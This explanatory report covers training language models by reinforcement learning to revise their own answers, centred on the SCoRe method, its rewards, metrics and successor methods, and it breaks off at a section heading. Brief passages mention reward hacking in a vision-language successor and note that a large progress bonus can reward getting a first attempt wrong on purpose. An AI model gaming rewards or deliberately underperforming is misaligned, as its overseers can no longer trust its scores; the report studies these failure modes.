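# Training language models to correct their own earlier answers: rewards, credit across attempts and failure modes

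## How a model is given a second attempt, and how the result is scored

Self-correction training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model answers a problem, takes its own answer as input and then answers again. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's numerical weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Most work on self-correction uses mathematics, programming or puzzles because a short program can check the answers. The aim is to train a model to catch its own mistakes. A higher score on the second answer does not by itself show that the model has learned to do this, since a second try can produce the right answer even when the model has detected nothing wrong with the first.

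In each round of training, the training program draws a problem and the model writes a first attempt, which contains its reasoning and a complete answer. The program then gives the model the problem, the first attempt and a further message, and the model writes a new attempt, called a revision. A verifier, which is a program that compares an answer with a reference or runs it against a test, returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program turns these scores into a reward and updates the model's weights.

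*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from a Gemini model after training of this sort. The task is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. The first attempt correctly reduces the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but incorrectly gives the remainder of 192 as 1. The model is then told that there might be an error and asked to correct it "if any". The revision replaces the 8 with its own remainder, 1, multiplies 4 × 6 × 1 to get 24, and reaches the right answer, 3. The revision doesn't mention the original error, so the model may have found it or may simply have reworked the problem by an easier route. The verifier scores the revision 1 in either case.

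### From a verdict to a change in the weights

The training rule is a policy gradient method, where "policy" means the model as a chooser of outputs. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the training program samples an output, computes how to change the weights to make that output more probable, and changes them that way in proportion to the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, only right answers change the weights. The method works on average but is noisy. On an easy problem, almost every output earns a 1, so the program reinforces all of them equally, although none did better than the model usually does. Most methods therefore replace the raw reward with an advantage, which is how much better an output scored than the average of comparable outputs. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

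Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes that average from a group of outputs to the same problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it for its mathematical model DeepSeekMath. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second network and, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, computes

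advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model answers one problem five times and only the second answer is right. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 2, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = −0.5. If four of the five answers were right, each right answer would get 0.5 and the wrong one −2. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage that is larger in absolute value. If all five answers are right, or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) names this as a weakness of GRPO on problems that are too easy or too hard for the model.

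Two limits keep each update small. The first applies to each token. The training program divides the token's probability under the current weights by its probability when the text was sampled. Once this ratio has moved a set distance in the favoured direction, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) sets that distance at 20 per cent. The second limit is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a fixed reference copy.

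Every token of an output gets the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If each of the five outputs above is a pair of attempts, and the successful pair is a wrong first attempt followed by a right revision, the advantage of 2 reinforces the wrong first attempt as well as the revision. A later section covers better ways to divide the credit.

### What information the model has

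Experiments that use this loop can differ considerably in what the model is shown before it revises, and a result from one setup may not hold in another. Three setups recur in the literature.

In **intrinsic self-correction**, the model revises its first answer without any outside signal that it was wrong. The term comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The message between the attempts is the same whether the first one was right or wrong. During training, a verifier scores the attempts, but the scores are used only to update the weights and never appear in the model's input. There is no verifier when the model is in use, so the model has to judge whether its answer needs changing and, if so, find a better one. Kumar and colleagues trained models under these conditions with a method called SCoRe, which the next section describes.

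In **verifier-guided retry**, the model revises only after being told that its answer was wrong, so it never has to decide whether to leave a right answer alone. Ildiz and colleagues end the exchange at the first right answer. After a wrong one, their program inserts a fixed text that begins "Your previous attempt(s) were incorrect. Review them and try again." and gives no hint of where the mistake lies. The model receives the same information in training and in use, so whoever uses it needs a verifier too. For the mazes in their experiments, a program can check that the proposed moves reach the exit without crossing a wall. Programming tasks often come with tests. Unsolved mathematical problems have neither kind of check, and Huang and colleagues remark that someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model for them.

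**Revision inside one continuous chain of thought** has no separate turns. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before its final answer, and along the way it may reach a result, doubt it and start again. In their critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite OpenAI's o1 as a model trained with reinforcement learning to recognise its mistakes and refine its thinking. When the verifier checks only the final answer, a chain that goes straight to the solution earns the same reward as one that goes wrong and recovers. No message interrupts the chain, in training or in use, to report that an intermediate result is wrong. The first attempt is also hard to score because nothing marks its end, so a researcher has to search the text for the point where the model first settled on an answer. Ildiz and colleagues present their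 work as a study of long chains of thought, but they supply a verdict after every attempt, which an ordinary chain lacks. Their results are better read as results about verifier-guided retry.

### Counting what changed

Kumar and colleagues score a pair of attempts with five numbers. First-attempt accuracy and second-attempt accuracy are the shares of problems answered correctly on each attempt, and the net gain is the second minus the first. The other two are the share of all problems whose answers change from wrong to right and the share whose answers change from right to wrong. The net gain equals the wrong-to-right share minus the right-to-wrong share.

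The usual measure for verifier-guided retry is Ver@K, the share of problems solved within K attempts when the model receives a message after each failure and stops at the first success. Ver@1 is first-attempt accuracy.

The table below gives invented results for two models on the same 100 problems.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 58 | 45 |
| Right, then wrong | 2 | 15 |
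| Wrong, then right | 8 | 21 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 32 | 19 |
| First-attempt accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Second-attempt accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Net gain | +6 points | +6 points |
| Wrong-to-right rate | 8% | 21% |
| Right-to-wrong rate | 2% | 15% |
| Ver@2 | 68% | 81% |

Models A and B each start with 60 right answers. On the second attempt, Model A keeps 58 of them and corrects 8 wrong ones, which makes 66. Model B keeps only 45 and corrects 21, which also makes 66. Their final accuracy is the same, but Model B has spoiled a quarter of its right answers, while Model A rarely changes a right answer or corrects a wrong one.

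Ver@2 gives Model B a much higher score than Model A. A right first answer ends the exchange, so the 15 answers that Model B would have spoiled stay right, and its score is 60 + 21 = 81. Model A scores 60 + 8 = 68. This assumes that telling the models an answer is wrong would not change how they revise it, which may not hold for real models. Model B is therefore the better choice when a verifier is available. Without one, either model gives 66 right answers.

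If Model A solved 8 of its 32 remaining problems on a third attempt, Ver@3 would be 76 per cent. In general, Ver@K is 1 minus the product of the failure rates at each attempt, where each rate covers only the problems still unsolved before that attempt. In this example, that gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.76. Ver@K can never fall as K grows, and a model could still raise Ver@K with further attempts even if it ignored its failed ones. A later section therefore compares revisions with fresh samples.

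Similar net changes can hide different behaviour in real results too. Kumar and colleagues tested two earlier methods on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A prompting method changed wrong answers to right ones on 9.8 per cent of the problems and right answers to wrong ones on 11.0 per cent, a net change of −1.2 points. For a model fine-tuned on wrong answers paired with right ones, the figures were 4.3 and 6.1 per cent, a net change of −1.8 points.

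A correction rate also depends on its denominator. Model A's wrong-to-right rate is 8 per cent of all problems but 20 per cent of the 40 it first got wrong. Kumar and colleagues use both denominators in one sentence about mathematics problems, reporting that their trained model fixes 14.5 per cent of incorrect answers and changes 1.4 per cent of correct ones. The first figure is a share of the wrong first answers and equals 5.8 per cent of all problems, while the second is a share of all problems and equals about 2.3 per cent of the right first answers.

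### The early dispute over prompting

Before anyone had much success training models to correct their own answers, several groups tried to get self-correction from prompts alone. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, write feedback on it and then use the feedback to rewrite the answer, for up to four rounds. They reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. The gains came from tasks such as dialogue, code readability and acronyms. On mathematics, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1 per cent and GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to ChatGPT's feedback, which was that everything looked good for 94 per cent of mathematical answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on mathematics rose above 5 points.

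In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong after a failed trial, and this was kept in memory and included in the input to the next trial. The paper reported improvements of 22 points on household tasks in a text-based simulator, 20 on HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles) and 11 on HumanEval. On HotPotQA, however, the program compared each answer with the reference and gave the model the result, which this report calls verifier-guided retry. The household tasks did not depend on such a comparison, because a simple rule could trigger a reflection when the model repeated an action too often or took more than 30 steps.

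Huang and colleagues measured how much the reference answers had contributed. They ran GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and used the reference answer to decide when to stop revising. Accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. Without the reference answer, it fell from 75.9 to 75.1 after one round of revision and 74.7 after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the same model went from 75.8 to 89.7 with the reference answers and to 38.1 without them. As with Model B, frequent changes looked like skill because the stopping rule protected every right answer.

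The evidence that prompting a model to revise did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to review its answer and find problems with it. That wording implies that there are problems, which may explain part of the steep drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA. They also tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo, with a sample of 200 questions per test. None of these improved accuracy, and with the mildest, GSM8K accuracy went from 91.5 to 91.0 per cent, a difference of one question.

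Some apparent improvement also came from weak first prompts. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them, while the feedback step included a check for missing ones. *Self-Refine* reported that coverage of the concepts rose from 44 to 67 per cent. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, coverage was 81.8 per cent on the first attempt, and revision lowered it to 75.1 per cent.

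Kamoi and colleagues extended this criticism to the wider literature. They found no major work in which a model, given a fair first prompt and no reference answers, improved its responses on general tasks by using feedback it was prompted to generate. They allowed exceptions where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. They identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could improve an answer when given reliable criticism but could not produce such criticism of their own reasoning. All these measurements are of models from 2023 or earlier, so they explain the direction that research took but do not show what a current model does when asked to check its work.

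If models lacked the ability to judge their own answers, a better prompt was unlikely to provide it, but training might. Kamoi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples of feedback enabled self-correction, though many of the studies needed more than 100,000 examples. In a later addition to their survey, they noted a turn towards reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no written feedback. Reinforcement learning also addresses the complaint about reference answers. A verifier can use them to score the model's attempts during training, on problems with known answers, and those scores are used to update the weights. The model can then revise its work on new problems without reference answers.

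## Rewarding improvement when nobody says the first answer was wrong

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) is a method for training intrinsic self-correction. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released it in September 2024 and presented it as the first method to produce a clearly positive net gain in this setting. They had tried two simpler approaches, fine-tuning a model on examples of successful correction and reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct revision. Neither produced a model whose revisions were much better than its first answers, and most of SCoRe's design addresses the reasons for those failures.

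### Imitating successful corrections

Kumar and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer a large number of problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems with known answers, and then revise its answers. They used its responses to build two sets of examples to train the same model. The STaR set, named after an earlier method for learning from a model's own successful reasoning, contained only pairs in which a wrong first attempt led to a right revision. The Pair-SFT set (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, even where the model had not written one as a revision of the other. Training ran for three rounds on the STaR set and one round on the Pair-SFT set. An extended version of each set added pairs in which both attempts were right, so that the model would also see answers that should not change.

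The table gives the results on 500 held-out problems, in per cent of all problems.

| Training | First attempt | Revision | Net gain | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, extended | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

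Training on the plain STaR set made the model worse at revising. Every example in the set showed a change of answer, and the trained model changed about 35 per cent of its right first answers to wrong ones, compared with 30 per cent for the base model. Adding the pairs with two right attempts nearly eliminated these errors but also halved the number of corrections, and the net gain was 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. Pair-SFT did best, with a net gain of nine problems. Its advantage over the base model came almost entirely from leaving right answers alone. It changed right answers to wrong ones 12.2 points less often, but corrected wrong answers only 0.8 points more often. When trained on the extended set, the Pair-SFT model changed no wrong answers to right ones and no right answers to wrong ones.

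Kumar and colleagues measured how much the models changed their answers between attempts. They took the edit distance, which is the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other, and divided it by the combined length of the two. The base model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, while the fine-tuned models made small edits and often none. This is behaviour collapse, in which a model gives the best first answer it can and then leaves it essentially unchanged. Fine-tuning had raised first-attempt accuracy in three of the four cases, but it had not taught the models to correct their answers.

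The training examples also became outdated as the model changed. During Pair-SFT training, Kumar and colleagues repeatedly measured how often the model could correct a fixed set of wrong answers it had written before training, and how often it could correct its current wrong answers. The correction rate on the fixed set rose throughout training, even for problems that the model had not trained on, but the rate on its current answers fell substantially. Fine-tuning changes the first attempts as well as the revisions, so the model gradually stops making the mistakes that its examples show it how to fix. The researchers call this distribution shift.

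Sampling new first attempts from the current model at every training step directly addresses distribution shift, and reinforcement learning already does this. The next experiment showed that such sampling does nothing by itself to prevent behaviour collapse.

### Why a reward for the revision leads to copying

In the plain version of two-attempt reinforcement learning, the model wrote a first attempt and a revision, and the training program updated the weights using only the revision and its score. Both attempts improved together, and the gap between them stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues had expected the gap to grow, since they were not training the first attempt. The share of problems on which the model changed its answer dropped quickly.

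Part of the explanation is that the same weights produce both attempts, so whatever makes a revision more likely to be right, such as more careful arithmetic, also makes a first attempt more likely to be right. A reward for the revision alone can then be the same for a model that corrects its answers and one that answers well the first time and repeats itself. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 training problems at the first attempt and corrects 10 more, while another solves 70 at the first attempt and copies its answers. Both score 70 if only the revision is rewarded. Rewarding each attempt favours copying, because the correcting model scores 60 + 70 = 130 and the copying model scores 70 + 70 = 140.

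Copying is also easy for the base model to learn. On the 500 test problems, its revisions changed 15.8 per cent of all answers from right to wrong and 4.6 per cent from wrong to right. Repeating every first answer would have raised its second-attempt accuracy from 41.4 to 52.6 per cent without any improvement in its mathematics. Learning to find mistakes is slower and less certain. Once the model has stopped changing its answers, it hardly ever produces a successful correction for training to reinforce.

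Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known problem in meta-learning, where researchers train a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. If the model can do well by memorising the training tasks, it ignores the examples. They argue that a self-correcting model likewise has to learn a general strategy, and will do so only if training discourages the direct route to the reward.

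### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe makes the direct route less attractive in two ways, one after the other. Let r₁ and r₂ be the verifier's scores for the first attempt and the revision, and D₁ and D₂ the corresponding KL divergences from the reference model.

**Stage I** rewards only the revision and holds the first attempt near the base model. Training maximises the average of

r₂ − β₂ × D₁

where β₂ sets the strength of the penalty. Kumar and colleagues used 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming, on top of a much weaker penalty of 0.01 on both attempts. The model can no longer earn more by improving its first answer, because that would move the first attempt away from the base model and incur the penalty. It has to earn the reward by writing revisions that differ from the first attempt where the first attempt is wrong. This holds back first-attempt accuracy for a while, which looks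 wasteful, but the purpose of the stage is to give the next one a model that still changes its answers. In the training curves, the frequency of changed answers stayed up during Stage I, while under plain two-attempt training it fell.

**Stage II** starts from that model and rewards both attempts. Without any addition, training would maximise the average of

r₁ + r₂ − β₁ × (D₁ + D₂)

with β₁ = 0.01. This objective still gives the copying model in the example its 140, so the model could collapse after all. SCoRe therefore adds a progress bonus to the revision's reward:

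bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

The researchers set α to 10 for both mathematics and programming. The bonus is positive when a wrong answer becomes right, negative when a right answer becomes wrong, and zero when correctness does not change. The table shows the reward that the training program credits to each attempt.

| Change | First attempt | Revision without bonus | Revision with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
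| Right, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program weights the tokens of the first attempt by r₁ alone and applies the bonus only to the tokens of the revision. A wrong first attempt therefore gets no direct credit for the correction that follows, although a large bonus for improvement can still give the model an incentive to get the first attempt wrong, as discussed in a later section.

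The revision's reward, r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), can be rewritten as (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁. Since r₁ is already settled when the model writes its revision, the second term cannot on average favour one revision over another, which leaves 11r₂. After a wrong first attempt, a wrong revision scores 0 and a right one scores 11. After a right first attempt, the scores are −10 and 1. The difference is 11 in both cases, compared with 1 without the bonus. With credit divided in this way, the progress bonus acts on average like a much heavier weight on getting the revision right, while the reward for the first attempt and the KL penalty stay the same.

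Kumar and colleagues also tested giving the first attempt some credit for the revision's reward. The amount is set by the discount factor, the fraction of a later reward that counts towards an earlier action. SCoRe uses 0. With a discount factor of 0.8 and α = 1, two-attempt training collapsed just as it had without a bonus. This may be because the first attempt is then credited with r₁ + 0.8 × (2r₂ − r₁), which is slightly higher when both attempts are right (1.8) than when the revision corrects a mistake (1.6). The test also changed α from 10 to 1, so it does not separate the effects of the two settings.

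The training runs were long for fine-tuning, at 3,000 steps with batches of 512 for mathematics and 1,500 steps with batches of 128 for programming. In some experiments, the researchers also added first attempts sampled from the base model to give the model a wider range of mistakes to correct. They found this especially helpful in Stage II when data was limited.

### What the model gained

For the main mathematics test, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH training set plus 4,500 problems from the test set, and evaluated it on the remaining 500. For programming, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and evaluated it on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. The results below are again percentages of all problems.

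| Test and model | First attempt | Revision | Net gain | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, base model | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, prompted with Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, base model | 53.7 | 56.7 | +3.0 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | +12.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

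The paper's headline result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH. This is the change in net gain, from −11.2 to +4.4. The trained model's accuracy therefore rises by 4.4 points from one attempt to the next, not 15.6. Most of the improvement comes from spoiling fewer correct answers. The share of answers the model spoils fell by 14.4 points, and the share it corrects rose by 1.2. A model that repeated every first answer would have a net gain of zero, which would count as an improvement of 11.2 points on the same measure.

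The starting point of −11.2 also depends on the prompt. With Self-Refine prompting, the same base Gemini model lost only 1.0 point. The message used for SCoRe attributes the possible error to a lack of understanding, which may have led the base model to change correct answers. SCoRe's net gain is 5.4 points higher than the Self-Refine figure.

The remaining 4.4 points look like a real gain from revision. They come from correcting 29 wrong answers and making 7 right ones wrong, and chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. SCoRe also had fewer mistakes to correct, since its first attempts were better. It corrected 14.5 per cent of its wrong first answers, against about 10 per cent for the base model and 11 per cent for Pair-SFT. In absolute numbers, it made only two more corrections than Pair-SFT, 29 against 27.

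The programming result gives better evidence of learned correction. SCoRe's first attempts solved two fewer HumanEval problems than the base model's, so the improvement cannot come from better first answers. The trained model corrected 25 programs and broke 5, while the base model corrected 13 and broke 8, so most of the change came from more corrections. The model had also trained on a different set of problems from the test set.

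In some published examples, the revision targets the specific error in the first answer. One task is to count the even and odd digits of an integer. The model's first program converts each character of the number to a digit, which fails on −12 because of the minus sign. The revision takes the absolute value of the number first and changes nothing else. In a mathematics example, the task is to find the minimum of (x + 5)(x + 2)/(x + 1) for positive x. In its revision, the model first finds no minimum, then identifies that it has minimised the wrong part of the expression, and reaches the right answer, 9. The model was trained only to revise between attempts, but here it corrected itself within a single attempt.

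Other examples show the limits of a verifier that checks only the final answer. In one, the model revises its answer to a problem about the integer roots of a polynomial and reaches the right value, 14. The revision scores 1 even though two of the three cases it considers are impossible, because the roots it lists for them do not have the required product of 33 or −33.

Kumar and colleagues also tested how well models could repair faulty MBPP programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. SCoRe raised the share repaired from 47.3 to 60.6 per cent, and Pair-SFT raised it almost as much, to 59.8 per cent. On HumanEval, where each model revised its own programs, SCoRe gained 12.2 points between attempts while Pair-SFT lost 1.8. The two tests contain different problems, so the comparison is not exact, but it agrees with the finding that imitation teaches a model to correct a fixed set of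 mistakes and does not carry over well to the model's own mistakes.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers then removed or replaced one component at a time and repeated the mathematics experiment.

| Version | First attempt | Revision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, complete | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
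| Without the progress bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| Without first attempts sampled from the current model | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |

The row for single attempts is the most useful for judging what self-correction adds. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no second attempt in training, brought the model to 61.8 per cent on its first answer, while SCoRe's revised answers reached 64.4 per cent. The benefit over ordinary training is therefore 2.6 points, or 13 problems, and it requires the model to write two answers. A later section compares this with spending the same effort on independent attempts. Single-attempt training did not teach the model to revise, since its accuracy fell by 2.4 points when it was asked to, though this was much less than the base model's loss of 11.2.

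Among the versions that trained on two attempts, revision skill fell most when training no longer used first attempts written by the current model. The net gain fell to 0.2 points, or one problem. This supports the distribution-shift explanation from the fine-tuning experiments, that a model needs practice on the mistakes it makes now. It also explains why STaR did poorly in Stage II even when it started from the same Stage I model. STaR's revisions reached only 58.4 per cent, below the first attempts of every other version in the table.

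The evidence for Stage I and for the bonus is weaker. Removing either one cut the net gain roughly in half, but the differences are 11 and 9 problems out of 500, and the table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs. The net gain stayed positive in both cases, which suggests that each safeguard can partly substitute for the other. The clearest support for having at least one of them is that plain two-attempt training, which had neither, did not widen the gap between attempts.

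On the two easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, the trained model never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Its rate of successful correction was similar across the three harder levels.

### More attempts and a smaller model

In the main experiments, SCoRe trained on one revision per problem. Kumar and colleagues attributed this to limits in their infrastructure and warned that further rounds might help less. When they let the trained model continue to ten attempts, its accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off. The base model's later attempts were never more accurate than its first, and Pair-SFT did not improve after its second. After several rounds, the model's input contains a series of its own revisions, which never occurred in training.

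The 2025 conference version of the paper added an experiment with three attempts on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The researchers split Stage I into two parts. The first part trained the second attempt while holding the first attempt in place, and the next part trained the third attempt while holding the first two in place. Stage II then rewarded all three attempts, with a bonus for each improvement on the previous attempt. The accuracies on MATH were as follows:

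| Gemma 2 2B | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| After training the second attempt | 17.6 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| After training the third attempt | 16.6 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| After Stage II | 23.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Each part of Stage I improved the attempt it was meant to improve. Stage II is harder to call a success for self-correction, because it raised the first attempt by 6.4 points but the third by only 0.8, shrinking the gain across the three attempts from 6.6 points to 1.0. The final model is the most accurate of the four, and a user is better served by an answer that is right at once than by one that is right after two revisions. But the model gained little by revising, which is close to the pattern that the bonus was supposed to prevent. On Functional MATH, a variant of the same test, the gain across attempts also shrank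 in Stage II, from 7.1 points to 2.2. On the much harder MathOdyssey problems, the gain stayed at 1.8 points, and final accuracy was only 5.7 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues could not release the trained Gemini models, so other groups have had to rebuild the method on their own models. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledged the need for two separate training runs as a drawback and named merging the stages as a goal for later work.

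### Replications and successors

The closest reimplementation is in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe, keeping the wording of the revision message, α at 10 and the two KL penalties at 0.1 and 0.01. Training was far shorter than in the original, with 250 steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, split equally between the stages. They ran each model three times with different random seeds.

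SCoRe raised the average accuracy of first answers across nine benchmarks from 53.3 to 55.3 per cent for Qwen and from 27.0 to 32.9 per cent for Gemma. Abbasloo and Cheng also trained each model on single attempts with the same data, which gave 54.1 per cent for Qwen and 37.0 per cent for Gemma. Qwen's first answers were therefore no less accurate after two-attempt training than after single-attempt training, but Gemma's were about four points less accurate. Half of Gemma's 100 steps went to Stage I, which is designed to limit changes to first answers, and that may explain some of the gap. Gemma's SCoRe results also varied widely across seeds. On a set of school mathematics questions, they averaged 66.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, while single-attempt training averaged 85.2 per cent with a deviation of 0.4. Abbasloo and Cheng scored SCoRe's second answers only after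 giving the model an opposing argument, a test covered in a later section, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the original net gain of 4.4 points.

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports a different problem with small models. Adding SCoRe's strong KL penalty on the first attempt made training break down, and the reward fell to zero. This is a more basic failure than behaviour collapse, in which the model keeps earning reward. The paper's proposed explanation is that small models start with too little ability to correct themselves. Stage I rewards only correct revisions, so if the model almost never produces one, the penalty dominates. A small Qwen model that had first learned to correct by supervised fine-tuning did not break down, even with the penalty at 0.25, the value Kumar and colleagues used for programming. Supervised fine-tuning may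 therefore still be a useful first step for weak models, even though it was not enough by itself for Gemini.

Most successors since 2025 keep separate stages but change how they separate the skills of answering and correcting. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) applies this approach to models that answer questions about images. In that setting, training first answers and revisions together limited how much the model learned about correcting, and changing only the reward led to reward hacking, where the model earned the reward without the intended skill. To address this, the method first masks the initial attempt so that its tokens do not contribute to the update. With the mask in place, the accuracy gap between the attempts widened steadily during training. The next stage removes the mask and trains both attempts.

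Masking alone is unlikely to prevent collapse, because the plain training that collapsed in the SCoRe experiments also updated only the revision. Unlike that training, the image method has a KL penalty in its first stage and adds further pairs of attempts to those the model has sampled. Without the added pairs, the reward rose sharply because positive samples came to dominate the groups, and the model learns little from such groups.

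*MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a method for training models to turn a chart image into the code that draws it. In the first stage, all the revisions in a group start from the same first attempt, so differences in their rewards can come only from the revisions. The second stage samples complete pairs of first attempt and revision, and trains both. The method also adds a bonus when the revision scores higher than the first attempt but, unlike SCoRe, has no matching penalty when it scores lower.

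*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides training at a different point. The model first learns to answer and to judge whether its answer is right, and only then to revise. The paper's reason is again that training everything together entangles the learning signals. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also starts with a preparatory stage, which teaches the model to prefer a right next step to a wrong one when both continue the same partial solution. Two years after SCoRe, several groups working on different tasks were still training in separate stages.

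*PAG* (2025) uses a different method to prevent collapse. SCoRe always asks for a second attempt, even when the first was right, which makes copying the first answer safe. In PAG, the model first checks its own answer and writes a new attempt only if it judges the old one wrong. A right answer that passes the check isn't revised, so the model earns nothing by repeating it. During training, an external verifier scores both the checks and the attempts. The difficulty shifts to judging answers correctly, because a wrong answer that passes the check gets no second attempt.

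Two other methods change the data the model trains on. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) runs GRPO twice. The first layer trains ordinary answers, and the second gives those answers back to the model and samples several revisions of each. It concentrates on revisions that end in a right answer, whether they correct a mistake or confirm an answer that was already right. The training data therefore resembles the extended STaR set, except that the revisions address the model's current mistakes. *ScRPO* (2025) collects the model's failed answers in an error pool and trains the model to analyse and correct them, crediting the reward only to the correction. Because this method tells the model that its answer was wrong, as in verifier-guided retry, it is a weaker solution to the intrinsic problem, although it does address distribution shift.

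Reinforcement learning may not always be necessary. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025) reports that two small models learned to correct their answers to factual questions by fine-tuning on their own generations. Their first answers improved too, although the training covered only corrections. This counts against a general claim that imitation cannot teach self-correction, but the evidence comes from one question-answering task and does not show that the same procedure would have worked for Gemini on mathematics. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) does not use Kumar and colleagues' method, but it uses both of the failures they identified to interpret what happens when a model learns to repair failing programs by supervised fine-tuning.

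The comparison with untrained models has also changed. SCoRe's gains are measured from a 2024 model that lost 11.2 points when asked to revise its answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested prompting alone on several models and benchmarks and found consistent gains on tasks that suited a second look, such as those with explicit constraints that a model could check one by one, problems with long reasoning to go back over, and word games in which a revision could weigh competing strategies. A method that trains self-correction therefore now has to beat a prompt that may already help, and a gain measured from a large initial loss would overstate what the training adds.

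## Training on retries after a wrong answer

Verifier-guided retry removes the incentive to copy an earlier answer, which shaped most of SCoRe's design. A right answer ends the exchange, and a model earns nothing by repeating an answer it has been told is wrong. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, attribute SCoRe's need for two stages and careful tuning to this incentive. They used ordinary PPO in a single stage.

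Models trained in the usual way, on single attempts, make poor use of retries. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, gave such a model five attempts at each problem. In about 70 per cent of the cases where all five failed, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. They also found that the share of distinct answers from published models fell after reinforcement learning, from 78.0 to 65.7 per cent for one with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0 to 15.4 per cent for one with 1.5 billion.

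They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which concentrates the model's probability on a few answers. If a model ignores its earlier attempts, the chance that two of its answers agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. With four equally likely answers, that chance is 25 per cent. If one answer has a probability of 85 per cent and the other three have 5 per cent each, it is 73 per cent. To repeat failed answers less often, the model has to use the information that its earlier answer failed, which training on single attempts never rewards.

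### The same reward for success on any attempt

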